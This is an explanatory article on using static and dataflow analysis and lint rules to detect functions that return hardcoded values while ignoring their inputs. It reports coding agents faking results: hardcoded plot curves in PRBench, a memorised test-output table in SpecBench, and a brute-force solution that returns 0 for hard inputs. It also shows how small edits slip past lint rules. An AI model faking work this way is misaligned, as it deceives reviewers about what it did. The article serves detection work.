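# Static and dataflow analysis for functions whose outputs ignore their inputs

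## What it means for a function's output to ignore its input

A function takes inputs and returns a result. In some functions the result doesn't depend on the inputs because the author fixed the answer in advance, though the surrounding code may still look like a calculation. Static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it, can find many such functions. Dataflow analysis, the part of static analysis that traces how values pass from one statement to the next, can find some that a quick reading would miss. The problem is older than AI, but coding agents (language models that write and run programs with little supervision) have produced new cases.

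*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 tasks, each of which was to reproduce the numerical results of a published physics paper. One task required a simulation using the density-matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), a numerical method for systems of many interacting quantum particles. The agent wrote what looked like a complete simulation, but its plotting scripts did not use the results. They drew the curves from exponential decay formulas with hardcoded decay constants, although the task instructions had explicitly prohibited hardcoded outputs. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. A decay formula gives a different number at each point along the axis, but nothing the simulation computed could have changed the curve. Qiu and colleagues note that such fabrications are hard to detect from the output files alone, which is a reason to look at the code.

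### An honest function and a fake

Suppose a bank asks for a function `fraud_score(transactions)` that takes a customer's card transactions and returns an integer from 0 to 100. An honest version, if a crude one, works out the percentage of transactions that look suspicious:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    if not transactions:
        return 0
    suspicious = 0
    for t in transactions:
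        if t.amount > 5000 or t.country != t.home_country:
            suspicious += 1
    return round(100 * suspicious / len(transactions))
```

The name in brackets, `transactions`, is the parameter, a placeholder for whatever list the caller supplies. The value that follows `return` is the return value. Given two small transactions, one of them made abroad, this function returns 50. The barest fake returns the same number for every customer:

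```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    return 87
```

This is a hardcoded substitution, in which the function returns a fixed value instead of doing the computation the bank asked for. Anyone who opens this file will spot it, but if an author buries the 87 in plausible code, a glance is no longer enough to tell.

Dynamic analysis runs a function and records its output, while static analysis examines the function's text, usually with two data structures. A syntax tree represents how the code is nested. The fake's tree is a function definition containing a return statement, which contains the number 87. A control-flow graph represents the possible orders of execution, with an arrow from each statement to any statement that can run next. The fake's graph is a single box, while the honest version's graph branches at each `if` and has an arrow back to the start of the loop.

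Both kinds of tool make mistakes. A false positive is a report that a function ignores an input it actually uses, and a false negative is a failure to report a function that does ignore an input.

### The definition

Write the function as f(x, r), where x is the parameter in question and r stands for everything else that could affect the result. That includes any other parameters. It also includes the ambient inputs, meaning anything the function reads that is not a parameter: a global variable, an object field, a file, a database, the clock. Then f ignores x, or is input-independent with respect to x, if

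f(a, r) = f(b, r) for all values a and b of x and every setting r of the rest.

The values a and b can be any inputs on which the function returns normally. Crashes and endless loops would need a separate convention. Computer-security researchers call essentially the same condition noninterference.

The same r appears on both sides of the formula, so the result may vary with the rest of the world as long as x makes no difference. The equation must also hold at every r. If a function takes transactions and returns 87 when a test flag is on, but computes a score from them when the flag is off, it does not ignore its transactions, even though a tester who never turns the flag off will see only 87.

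Whether a function ignores its input also depends on which part of the input x stands for. If `fraud_score` returned `min(100, len(transactions))`, it would depend on `transactions`, because a longer list can give a higher score, but it would ignore every amount and country. To show that it ignores the amounts, x has to stand for the amounts alone, and r has to include the length of the list.

Input-independence describes a function's behaviour and does not determine whether anyone has cheated. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, describes an agent that should have built a compiler's lexer, parser and code generator. Instead, the agent ran the public test programs through an existing compiler and stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table, keyed by a fingerprint of each input. It passed 97% of the tests it could see and none of the held-out ones. The stored outputs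 are hardcoded, but the program's output still varies with its input, so it does not meet the definition of input-independence.

A function that returns a constant can also be correct. KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which a language model has to write fast code for graphics processors. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified three whose reference programs output zero for every input. On all three, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly returned the zeros directly, with reported speedups of 34 to 235 times. Zhang and colleagues dropped the problems from the benchmark because the fault lay in the specifications. Similarly, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) labels a function that returns a constant as incomplete only if it is accompanied by a placeholder comment or the wording of a stub (a stand-in to be filled in later), since otherwise the constant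 may be the intended implementation.

### Never mentioned, no path, never changes

Saying that a function ignores its input can mean that the body never mentions the parameter, that no path leads from the parameter to the result, or that the result never changes. These meanings differ in strength, and four one-line bodies for `fraud_score` are enough to distinguish them.

| Body | Never mentioned | No path | Never changes |
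|---|---|---|---|
| `return 87` | true | true | true |
| `n = len(transactions); return 87` | false | true | true |
| `return 87 + 0 * len(transactions)` | false | false | true |
| `return min(100, len(transactions))` | false | false | false |

A path here is a chain of assignments, calls or branch choices through which the parameter could influence the result. If the body never mentions the parameter, there is no path, because no such chain can start. (This assumes that the language has no way to read a parameter without naming it. Python does have one, `locals()`, which returns all of a function's local variables, including its parameters.) The converse is false. In the second row, the body stores the list's length in `n` but never uses `n`, so the parameter is mentioned but has no path to the result.

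"No path" implies "never changes" as long as the function is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. Consider two runs with the same r and different lists. The first step that contributes to the return value reads only constants and parts of r, so it produces the same value in both runs. Each later contributing step, up to the `return`, reads only constants, parts of r and values from earlier contributing steps, so it also produces the same value in both runs. The branch conditions that decide which of these steps run are equal by the same argument.

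That last sentence is why branches have to count as steps in a path. In `return 87 if len(transactions) > 3 else 12`, no arithmetic connects the list to the result, but the list's length determines which literal the function returns. In the honest version, too, the amounts and countries affect the score only by determining whether `suspicious += 1` runs. An analysis that followed only assignments would wrongly conclude that the honest function ignores the amounts.

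In the third row, the result stays fixed even though a path exists, because multiplying the length by zero removes its effect. This is a cancelled input, and it can arise without any intent to deceive. For example, one of the three KernelBench problems caps every number at zero and then clamps it to the range from 0 to 1, so every number becomes zero.

Auditors do not always say which claim they are checking, but *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce social-science results, does. It used a language model to search the agents' scripts for reported statistics with "no computation path from the dataset". This is the middle claim, and it suits the purpose because a script can mention a dataset repeatedly, load it and print its first rows, and still report numbers that somebody typed in. A language model's judgment that no path exists is weaker than a proof.

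### Why dependence is easier to prove than independence

One pair of inputs can prove that a function depends on its parameter, provided everything else is held fixed and the outputs differ. For example, the honest `fraud_score` returns 0 for an empty list and 100 for a list with a single transaction of 9,000.

No pair of inputs can prove that a function ignores its input. Two calls that both return 87 could come from the fake or from a real scoring function given two equally suspicious customers. A thousand such calls make the fake more likely, but the next call could still return 12. Testing every input is rarely practical. A function of a single 64-bit integer has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion calls a second. If the input is a list of transactions with no maximum length, the number of possible inputs is infinite.

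Zhang and colleagues searched KernelBench for constant programs by running each of the 250 reference programs with three random seeds on the benchmark's standard inputs and looking for outputs that stayed the same. This produced false alarms, most of which were deep, untrained neural networks whose outputs were so small that they were at the level of rounding noise. When the researchers repeated the runs with inputs scaled up, scaled down and negated, every false alarm changed its output under at least one of the new conditions, and only three constant programs were left. Twelve runs of each program were still only evidence that these three were constant, but Zhang and colleagues also proved it algebraically for each one.

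The asymmetry also affects how people write tests. If every test of `fraud_score` expects 87, the fake passes them all. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for turning existing code into training tasks for coding agents, therefore uses test cases with distinct expected outputs, so a constant can pass at most one. Tests that check only a general property of the output are weaker. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) recall an early example from GenProg, a system that used a genetic algorithm to evolve programs. The task was to sort a list, but the test checked only whether the output was in order, and the evolved program returned an empty list every time.

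Proving that a function depends on its input is easy, partly because the proof establishes so little. Gabor and colleagues reproduce part of a solution, written by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, that searches by brute force when the input is small and returns 0 when it is large. Two small inputs with different answers would prove that this program depends on its input, even though it returns 0 for most of the inputs that make the problem difficult.

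### Rice's theorem and over-approximation

No static tool can decide correctly for every function whether its output ignores its input, even though such a tool does not have to try inputs one at a time. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

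We can see the reason directly for input-independence. Let P be any other program, and let `finishes_within(P, n)` run P for at most n steps and return whether P finished.

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    return 12 if finishes_within(P, len(transactions)) else 87
```

This function always returns, because the length of the list limits how long it runs P. If P runs forever, the function returns 87 for every list and so ignores its input. If P finishes after 4,000 steps, the function returns 87 for a list of 3,999 transactions and 12 for a list of 4,000. A tool that could always determine whether `fraud_score` ignores its input could therefore determine whether any given program P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem.

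The theorem applies to a single tool that must decide the question for all programs. A tool can still get many programs right, including `return 87`, if it may answer "unknown" for others. Most dataflow analyses handle the cases they can't decide by over-approximating, which means they record every real dependence but may also record some that aren't real. Such an analysis assumes that any value an operation reads might affect its result, so it records a dependence on `transactions` in `0 * len(transactions)` without computing the product.

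If an over-approximating analysis finds no path from `transactions` to the return value, the function ignores its input. If it finds a path, the function may still ignore its input, because the input's effects may cancel out. As a detector of functions that ignore their inputs, the analysis therefore has no false positives but some false negatives. Security tools often look for the reverse, private data that does reach a public output, so the same imprecision produces false alarms. The guarantee of no false positives depends on how faithfully the tool models the language. The tool can miss a real dependence that passes through `locals()` or a library whose code it cannot read, unless it assumes that any such call may carry the input to the output.

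### A database and a random number

Two versions of `fraud_score` put the definition under some strain. Here is one that returns whatever score somebody last stored:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    return database.latest_score()
```

The function might return 87 on Monday and 34 on Tuesday, so it is not a constant. But the contents of the database are an ambient input and belong to r. If they stay fixed, every list gives the same output, so the function ignores `transactions`. A tester who called it once each day with a different list would see two different outputs and wrongly infer that the output depends on the list.

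The state of the database when the call begins belongs to r. If the function first saved `transactions` to the database and then computed a score from what it had saved, the list would influence the result through storage, and the definition would correctly count that as dependence. The case is harder when the caller has already saved the same transactions. The function then ignores its parameter but may still return a good score for the right customer, because the parameter is redundant and not because the score is faked.

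The other version draws a number at random:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    return random.randint(0, 100)
```

Two calls on the same list will usually return different numbers, so comparing outputs alone doesn't show whether the function ignores the list. A programmer can solve this by treating the state of the random-number generator as another ambient input and setting the generator's seed, the number from which it starts, to the same value before each call. With the same seed, this function returns the same number for every list, so it ignores its input.

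Another test is whether, without fixing the seed, each output has the same probability for every list. The two tests agree for the function above but disagree for `return (len(transactions) + random.randint(0, 100)) % 101`, where `% 101` keeps the remainder after division by 101. With the seed fixed, one more transaction changes the score, so by the definition the function depends on its input. But if the seed is unknown, all 101 scores are equally likely for any list, and a bank would learn nothing about the customer from the score.

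## Lint rules for constant returns and hardcoded literals

Many programmers use a linter, a tool that checks source code against a list of rules and prints a warning wherever the code breaks one. The name comes from `lint`, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s to find suspicious constructs in C programs. Modern linters can have hundreds of rules, a few of which concern functions that return constants. Linter developers wrote these to catch mistakes, such as copying a return statement and forgetting to change the value. The rules can also catch a fake `fraud_score` if it looks like one of these mistakes, but a small change to the code is often enough that the rule no longer matches.

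### Tree patterns and symbolic execution

Most lint rules are patterns over the syntax tree. The linter parses a file, walks through the tree, and applies the rule at every node of a certain kind, such as every function definition. With Python's standard `ast` module, which turns Python code into a syntax tree, a rule for the barest fake takes only a few lines:

```python
import ast

def returns_literal(function):
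    if len(function.body) != 1:
        return False
    statement = function.body[0]
    return (isinstance(statement, ast.Return)
            and isinstance(statement.value, ast.Constant))
```

The rule matches `return 87` because the function body has one statement, that statement is a `Return` node, and its value is a `Constant` node. The function's parameter doesn't affect the match. Adding a docstring (a description in quotation marks at the top of a function) is enough to make the rule miss a fake, because Python counts the docstring as a second statement.

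SonarSource (Sonar), which makes the SonarQube family of code checkers, builds many of its Java rules in a similar way. *Class ConstantMathCheck*, Sonar's reference page for one of these rules, lists it as a kind of tree visitor that inherits methods for scanning a tree and reporting an issue.

Patterns work less well when two return statements both return a variable, because the variable's value may have changed in between. Some rules therefore use symbolic execution, which runs the function on symbols that stand for unknown values and follows each branch separately. SonarSource's *Java static code analysis*, a catalogue of 733 rules, gives this example for rule S3516:

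```java
int foo(int a) {
  int b = 12;
  if (a == 1) {
    return b;
  }
  return b;
}
```

The engine doesn't have a value for `a`, so it uses a symbol, say α. It records that `b` is 12. At the `if`, it splits the run in two, with α equal to 1 on one path and different from 1 on the other. Both paths return the value that `b` received at the start. The rule finds that the two returned values are the same and reports the method.

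The class list for Sonar's Java engine includes program points, program states and an "exploded graph". Each node in this type of graph combines a position in the code with the engine's information about the variables there. The same line can appear many times, once for each state in which the program can reach it. Twenty independent `if` statements in a row can produce 2^20 paths, or just over a million, and loops can produce even more.

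When René (2017) reported a problem with S3516 in *Possible FP*, the Sonar developer Michael Gumowski mentioned that a method with too many states can interrupt the analysis, and that the engine then raises no issue. The interruption appears only in the debug log. So if S3516 reports nothing about a long function, the engine may not have finished analyzing it.

### What triggers each rule

The rule closest to the simplest fake is S3400, "Methods should not return constants". SonarSource describes it as covering methods whose only statement returns a constant value. Part of the rationale fits `fraud_score` well, because developers who call such a method will probably think it does more. The suggested fix is to replace the method with a constant, such as `static final int FRAUD_SCORE = 87` for the fake. That would be useful here because anyone reading the calling code could see that no score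 was being calculated.

S3400 has three exceptions, however. It ignores methods that override another method, methods that a subclass could override, and methods with annotations. In Java, a subclass can override an ordinary public method unless the author prevents it, so the second exception covers a lot of code, including this:

```java
public class FraudModel {
    public int fraudScore(List<Transaction> transactions) {
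        return 87;
    }
}
```

S3400 would apply to the method again if it were made `static` or `final`. The exception for annotations covers Spring's `@RequestMapping`, which connects a method to a web address, so the rule would also skip a web service that answered every request with 87. SonarSource's *C# static code analysis* describes the same trigger but lists no exceptions.

S3400 also detects only a narrow set of constants. In *False negative java:S3400* (2026), the user MarkLee131 showed that the rule reports `return "fixed"` but not a version that puts the same string into a one-element list and immediately takes it out again. A Sonar employee confirmed that the rule detects only direct literals and does not evaluate indirect expressions. MarkLee131 had suggested narrowing the rule's description because extending the check was probably impractical. Evaluating such expressions requires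 constant propagation, which is covered later.

S3516, "Methods returns should not be invariant", only flags methods with several return statements that all return the same value. SonarSource classifies it as a code smell (a sign of poor code rather than a definite fault), but describes the pattern as "surely a bug" when it occurs on all paths. SonarSource also claims that a method designed to return an invariant value "shouldn't adversely affect the outcome of your program". That is reasonable if the design is honest, but a bank that relies on a method returning a fixed fraud score will make bad decisions. The JavaScript version of the rule, `no-invariant-returns`, is in the recommended set of Sonar's plugin for the linter ESLint, so projects that adopt the set enable the rule automatically.

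Other companies have similar rules. PVS-Studio's *V657. Function always returns the same value of NN* covers functions with several return points that all return the same number, but only if the function has no state and changes no global variables. The example for DevExpress' C# rule *CRR0013* returns `false` inside an `if` and again after it. DCM's Dart rule *function-always-returns-same-value* warns about functions that return the same constant from every branch, including one example where only one branch prints a message.

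PVS-Studio and DevExpress both suggest changing one of the return values. PVS-Studio's example replaces the second `return 1` with `return 2`, and adds that finding the right values usually requires knowing how the whole application works. An author who only wants to remove the warning can skip that part:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    if len(transactions) > 3:
        return 87
    return 86
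```

This code would pass all of the rules above if it were translated into the languages they cover. The number of transactions now affects the score, so the output is no longer input-independent, but it is still a hardcoded substitution.

The Go tool unparam reports unused parameters and function results that always have the same value. To limit false alarms, it skips stubs, functions that may have to match an interface, and, by default, exported functions (those that other packages can call). It counts functions that return immediately as stubs, so it would skip a fake that only returns a hardcoded value.

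The SameReturnValue rule in JetBrains' IntelliJ IDEA editor reports methods that always return the same constant, but its trigger depends on how a programmer runs it. JetBrains' *Method always returns the same value* (2026) describes a batch mode, which checks a whole project on request, and an editor mode, which shows warnings as someone types. In batch mode, the rule can report a method with only one return statement. The rule also checks a method together with the methods that override it, and reports the whole group if they all return the same constant.

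In the editor, SameReturnValue reports a method only if it has more than one return statement, doesn't override or implement another method, and can't be overridden. JetBrains restricts overriding because an interface may require a method to return a particular constant, and a subclass may return something else. If a method's implementations in different classes each return a different constant, SameReturnValue doesn't apply, but JetBrains' *Method returns per-class constant* does. It also runs only in batch mode. It would cover a system with a separate fake scorer for each type of customer, such as one that always returns 87 for businesses and another that always returns 12 for students.

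For C and C++, JetBrains' *Constant Function Result* (2024) covers any function that always returns the same constant, however many return statements it has. JetBrains lists it under data-flow analysis.

### A log line and one return

S3400 and S3516 seem to complement each other, since one covers a single return and the other covers several. But S3400 requires a single statement, not just a single return, which leaves a gap between them. This version of the fake falls into it:

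```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    log.info("scoring %d transactions", len(transactions))
    return 87
```

Translated into Java, this function has two statements, so S3400 does not apply, and one return statement, so S3516 does not apply either. The example is realistic, because production functions often begin by writing a log line. The log line also mentions `transactions`, which satisfies a rule about unused parameters. Anyone who reads the log while the program runs will see the function "scoring" 14 transactions, then 9, then 31, as though it were working.

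The table shows how the published triggers apply to three versions of the fake. Each version is translated into the rule's language and assumed to be a static method without annotations. "Two returns" means an `if` that returns 87, followed by another `return 87`.

| Rule | Only `return 87` | Log line, then `return 87` | Two returns of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3400 | reports | misses | misses |
| S3516 | misses | misses | reports |
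| V657 | misses | misses | reports |
| SameReturnValue, editor | misses | misses | reports |
| SameReturnValue, batch | reports | reports | reports |
| ConstantFunctionResult | reports | reports | reports |

These results come from the rules' descriptions, and the implementations can differ. For S3400, the Sonar employee who replied to MarkLee131 referred to methods with "a single return statement", which could include the version with the log line, but the rule's description requires the method to contain only one statement.

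The gap makes sense because neither rule is designed to detect whether a function ignores its input. S3400 recommends replacing the method with a constant, which would not work here because a constant can't write to a log. S3516 checks for multiple return statements that all return the same value, so it doesn't apply to a method with a single return.

JetBrains' batch mode does not have this gap. A programmer who relies on warnings in the editor would get no warning about this fake. But JetBrains also includes the rule in Qodana, its product for running inspections automatically on a whole project, and a team that runs Qodana on every change would have a better chance of finding the fake.

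### The same value on every path

S3516 can also report functions whose output plainly depends on their input. In *FP, if input value is returned*, the user mfroehlich complained about its report on `inRangeOr0`, a method that returns the number it is given if that number is zero or a valid position in an array, and throws an exception otherwise. Both return statements are `return number`.

This method returns 3 when given 3 and 5 when given 5, so its output depends on its input. The rule reports the method because it compares the return statements with each other for the same unknown input. During symbolic execution, `number` is represented by a symbol, α, and both paths return α. Input-independence means that calls with different inputs return the same result. A method can therefore return the same value on every path even though that value changes with the input.

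mfroehlich suggested ignoring methods that return one of their parameters or `this` (the object itself), since they don't produce a result of their own. The Sonar developer who replied traced this particular report to something else: the engine did not handle runtime exceptions correctly for this rule. If the method threw a checked exception instead, a type that Java requires a method to handle or declare, the report disappeared.

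In another case, Sonar defended the report. In *FP S3516 Methods should not be invariant*, dandoy described a method that gets a name from its parent class, checks whether the name is missing, too short or too long, and returns it unchanged from all four return statements. dandoy argued that the result was not invariant because the parent's method returns "A" or "B" depending on the input. Another user replied that separate return statements were pointless if they all returned the same variable. A Sonar employee agreed, because every path through the method under analysis returned the same value. On this reading, S3516 detects redundant return statements, and a report from it does little to show whether the result depends on the input.

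A constant result may be correct, as with the KernelBench programs that output only zeros. Loncar, in *Refactor this method to not always return the same value*, posted a Spring method that runs before the program handles a web request. All three of its return statements return `true` to tell Spring to continue, and its useful work is changing the language settings. Sonar agreed that the warning was a false positive.

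PVS-Studio's *Examples of errors detected by the V6014 diagnostic* includes a similar method from CUBA Platform, a framework for business software. The method handles errors by showing the user a dialog or a notification, and all five of its return statements return `true`. PVS-Studio lists it as an error, whereas Sonar accepted that Loncar's method was fine. We can't tell from the code alone whether such a method is wrong, because that depends on what the return value is for. We know this for `fraud_score`, because the bank asked for a score that reflects the transactions.

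Another example on PVS-Studio's page, from the cryptography library Bouncy Castle, is closer to the kind of mistake these rules are supposed to catch. According to a comment, the method returns the last private key in one case and the next key in the other, but both branches return the key that the object held when the call began. The rule found a real mismatch between the comment and the code, although the result is again not a constant, since different objects hold different keys.

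Other reports about S3516 seem to be plain errors in the analysis:

- bduderstadt, in *FP java:S3516 with Lombok @Slf4j*, posted a method that returns either `null` or `"something"`, depending on a random number. S3516 reported it as invariant, but only if the method also called another method that wrote a log message.
- momoney, in *Critical False Positive when returning > and >= in python*, set two variables to 1 and returned `b > c` from one branch and `b >= c` from the other. The first is false and the second is true, but the Python version of the rule treated them as the same value.
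- Stefan (2017), in *squid:S3516*, had a method that returned `false` after an exception and `true` otherwise. The report appeared when the method was in a large class but not when it was alone. Sonar could not reproduce it.

René's report from the same year was about a function that searches a list for three required entries, sets a flag when it finds each one, and returns whether all three flags are true. Gumowski suspected the engine's handling of loops. The function can set at most one flag per iteration, so it needs at least three iterations to return `true`. An engine that followed only one or two would always get `false`, which would explain the report. But Gumowski could not reproduce the problem in a newer version, and René later confirmed that it was gone.

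If this explanation is right, the engine erred in the opposite direction from an over-approximating analysis. An analysis that skips some paths can wrongly flag a function as constant, because the result may change only on a skipped path. A report from S3516 is therefore a reason to read the function, but it doesn't prove that the function ignores its input.

Forum posts can show how a rule fails but not how often, since people rarely write in about correct warnings. Some of these faults may remain. A Sonar employee replied to bduderstadt that nobody was actively maintaining the symbolic execution engine and that a dataflow engine might soon replace it. The fix might therefore never reach the existing Java analyser, although the rule could reappear in a different plugin.

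### Naming the number

Another group of lint rules checks for magic numbers, which are numeric literals without a name or an explanation. If a program contains `5000`, a reader may not know whether it is a price, a limit or a number of milliseconds. If the same value appears in several places, a programmer may change one and miss the others. The standard repair is to name the number, as in `LARGE_PAYMENT = 5000`, and use the name everywhere.

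The main linters differ in which numbers they report. Checkstyle's MagicNumber rule for Java ignores −1, 0, 1 and 2 by default, as well as numbers in constant definitions. ESLint's `no-magic-numbers` ignores no particular values by default, but it allows numbers that initialize a new variable. SonarSource has a similar rule, S109. For Python, Ruff's PLR2004 checks only numbers in comparisons.

These rules can report more problems in the honest version of `fraud_score` than in the fake. PLR2004 reports `t.amount > 5000` in the honest version because it is a comparison with an unnamed number, but it doesn't report `return 87` in the fake because there is no comparison. In a Java translation, MagicNumber would report 5000 and 100 in the honest version and only 87 in the fake.

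This happens because a magic-number rule checks whether a literal has a name, not how it contributes to the result. In the honest version, the function compares the customer's payments with a threshold of 5000, so different payments can lead to different scores. The fake returns 87 for every customer. Both numbers are integer literals in the syntax tree, so telling them apart requires following the path from the parameter to the return value.

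The standard repair makes the warning go away but keeps the fake:

```python
DEFAULT_SCORE = 87

def fraud_score(transactions):
    return DEFAULT_SCORE
```

The number now has a name, so none of the four rules flags it. The function still returns 87 for every customer. If S3400 detects only direct literals, as the Sonar employee told MarkLee131, the same change in Java would also avoid a warning from that rule. The code may look more trustworthy, because `DEFAULT_SCORE` suggests a sensible fallback for customers with too little data, and a reader might assume the real calculation is somewhere else.

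Checking the quality of a constant's name doesn't help much. Error Prone's *Consider inlining this constant* describes a Java rule against constants whose names add nothing to their values, such as `ONE = 1`. By that standard, `EIGHTY_SEVEN` would be a bad name and `DEFAULT_SCORE` a good one, but the rule can't check that the number is a default or that anyone calculated a score.

Rules against hardcoded credentials do depend on what a literal is for, but they detect only secrets. They typically look for a text value assigned to a variable with a name like `password`, or for text in the format of a known type of access key. Sonar's ESLint plugin has one for wallet phrases, the series of words that gives access to a cryptocurrency wallet. An 87 in a scoring function matches none of these patterns. The usual fix, moving the value into a settings file or an environment variable, would not help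 either. If `fraud_score` read its 87 from a settings file, the source code would contain no suspicious literal, but the function would still ignore its transactions, as the database version does.

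## Lint rules for unused parameters, and why they skip stubs

While constant-return rules examine the value a function returns, unused-parameter rules report any parameter that the function's body never mentions. They usually catch mistakes. *unused-argument / W0613*, a reference page for the Python linter Pylint, gives the example of `print_point(x, y)`, which prints `x` twice and never prints `y`. PVS-Studio's *V8022. A parameter is not used in a function or method* (2026) gives the example of a Go function that takes a width and a height but calculates the width of a lock from the height.

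An unused parameter may be a harmless leftover that a programmer can remove, or it may be one the method should be using. CodeQL's *Useless parameter* query for Java allows for both. If `fraud_score` never mentions `transactions`, it is the second case. The warning is also strong evidence that the result ignores the parameter. However, many of these rules deliberately skip functions that look like the simplest fakes.

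### Collect the parameters and strike out the used ones

The source code of Go's *unusedparams* (2020) is short enough to follow from start to finish. Suppose it checks this function:

```go
func fraudScore(transactions []Transaction, currency string) int {
    log.Println("scoring in", currency)
    return 87
}
```

1. The analyser collects the parameters, `transactions` and `currency`, and puts both in a set called `unused`. It leaves out any parameter with the name `_`, which Go programmers use for a value they don't need.
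2. It walks through the syntax tree of the body and examines every identifier. Here these are `log`, `Println` and `currency`.
3. If an identifier has the same name as a parameter, the analyser looks up which declaration the identifier refers to. If that is the parameter's declaration, it strikes the parameter from the set.
4. It reports whatever is left, in this case "potentially unused parameter: 'transactions'".

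The lookup in step 3 is necessary because the same name can refer to different things. A plain text search for the parameter `transactions` would count `report.transactions` as a use, even though that is a field of another object.

The analyser checks only whether the code mentions a parameter, not what the code does with it. The line `transactions = nil` discards the list before anything reads it, but the analyser still removes `transactions` from the set because the line mentions it.

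*Are Multi-language Design Smells Fault-prone?* (2020) extends the check to parameters that a Java method declares but its C or C++ implementation never uses. The check ignores the first two parameters of each C function, which Java's native interface always supplies. The researchers could not always match a Java declaration to its C implementation, which made the results less accurate.

### What the rules skip

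Like the check for C functions, most unused-parameter rules have exemptions. Some apply to functions whose parameter list the author may not be free to change. For example, a callback (a function given to other code to call) has to accept whatever that code passes. Similarly, a method that implements an interface (a list of methods that a type must provide) has to accept the parameters the interface specifies. Other exemptions cover stubs and parameters whose names mark them as deliberately unused.

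The table lists the exemptions for several rules. It covers *unparam*, the original Go analyser, and the rewritten version described in Go's *unusedparams* (2023). S1172 is SonarSource's rule, described separately for Go in *Unused function parameters should be removed*. ARG001 is a rule from the Python linter Ruff, described in Astral's *unused-function-argument (ARG001)*. The last column shows what each rule would do with a function that contains only `return 87`.

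| Rule | Bodies it skips | Signatures it skips | Names it skips | `return 87` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unusedparams, 2020 | empty, only a return, only a panic | methods, functions in test files | none, `_` | skips |
| unusedparams, 2023 | empty, only a panic | exported functions, callbacks, possible interface methods | none, `_` | reports if unexported and only called directly |
| unparam | empty, only an error, immediate return | exported functions by default, possible callbacks and interface methods | none, `_`, `_foo` | skips |
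| V8022 | empty or trivial, no parameter used | exported functions, callbacks, interface methods | `_` | skips |
| S1172, Java | empty or only a throw, unless private | overrides, most annotated methods, overridable methods with a documented parameter | not listed | reports unless the signature is exempt |
| S1172, Go | not listed | not listed | not listed | reports |
| ARG001 | stubs | not listed | leading underscore, other chosen patterns | probably reports |
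| Pylint W0613 | not listed | not listed | not listed | reports |

("None" in the names column means a parameter without a name, which Go allows. A panic is Go's way of stopping a program on an error.)

Three of the rules always skip the simplest stub. The newer Go analyser skips it only if the function is exported, which in Go just means that its name starts with a capital letter. It would report a stub named `fraudScore` but not one named `FraudScore`.

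V8022 exempts functions that use none of their parameters, so it can never report a function with a single parameter. If the body of `fraud_score` doesn't mention its one parameter, V8022 doesn't report it, however long the body is. The rule can report the two-parameter `fraudScore` above because that function mentions `currency` in a log line. If the author deletes the log line, the function ignores both parameters and the warning disappears.

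The Java version of S1172 would flag the overridable `FraudModel` method that S3400 skips. But if the parameter has a proper Javadoc comment (Java's standard documentation format), S1172 skips the method too, so documenting a fake makes a warning less likely.

Which functions ARG001 reports depends on what Ruff counts as a stub. The rule derives from *flake8-unused-arguments*, a plugin for an older linter. The plugin has an option to ignore stubs, which it describes as empty functions. CodSpeed's performance report *Ignore unused arguments on stub functions* shows that Ruff merged a change with that title. If Ruff defines stubs similarly, a function whose body is `return 87` is not a stub, and ARG001 still reports its unused parameters.

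Programmers can easily get around many of the rules by renaming the parameter. Astral tells them to start the names of intentionally unused parameters with an underscore, and `_transactions` satisfies ARG001. The newer source of Go's *unusedparams* includes an automatic fix that renames the parameter to `_`, but the function still returns 87. *flake8-unused-arguments* is stricter and has a separate warning for unused arguments that start with an underscore.

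### Why maintainers accept the gap

Programmers often write stubs on purpose. On a Pascal compiler's mailing list, Scott Moore described building a program as an outline first, with placeholder routines to fill in later. He considered this good practice and noted that a program may go into use with many routines still unfinished. A linter that reported every unused parameter would warn about each placeholder, even though the programmer already knows it does nothing.

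In *how to ignore errors that pylint picks up from method stubs*, Wang (2017) described a pylint warning about unused arguments in a method containing only `pass`, Python's empty statement. Wang intended to use both arguments later, and wanted to silence the warning for stubs but keep it for finished functions.

Another argument for skipping stubs is that readers don't need the warning. LLVM's *misc unused parameters*, a check for C and C++ code, skips empty bodies by default because a reader is unlikely to overlook an unused parameter there. The Go source gives the same reason for skipping empty bodies, and treats a lone panic as a probable placeholder. This argument works for someone who opens the file, but it is weaker for a large change written by a coding agent, where the reviewer may see only the name `fraud_score` in the calling code.

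The newer Go source no longer exempts functions that contain only a return statement. According to a comment, the developers suspected the exemption was just a way to reduce false positives in the older algorithm. This change alone makes the analyser report an unexported function containing only `return 87`, as the table shows.

Exported functions are exempt for a different reason. In a Go (2024) discussion, a maintainer explained that another package could assign an exported function to a variable that requires a particular parameter list. Removing the parameter would break that package, which the analyser can't see. The maintainer accepted that the tool would miss some real cases so that it would have no false positives. A user in Go's *unusedparams should ignore unused params in functions satisfying the http.HandlerFunc type* (2021) argued against warnings on functions that handle web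 requests, since they have to follow a common pattern. Astral's *unused class method argument* skips methods marked as overrides for much the same reason.

A false positive here means a parameter that a programmer can't safely remove, which is the wrong test for someone looking for fakes. If an exported `FraudScore` never references its transactions, a warning that it ignores them is correct, even if nobody can change its parameter list. Many of the warnings that these exemptions suppress are correct, but most programmers don't want to read them.

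But unwanted warnings can lead people to turn an analyser off. In the Go discussion that led to the rewrite, one participant called the old analyser too noisy for most users, and would turn it on while tidying up code and then turn it off again. Donovan (2023), in *gopls/internal/analysis/unusedparams*, replaced it with a version that reports a parameter only if it can see every use of the function. The number of findings fell from 86 to 26 on Go's own tools repository, and from 2,457 to 1,987 on Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines. Only 14% of the remaining Kubernetes findings were in hand-written files. Go's developers then turned the analyser on by default.

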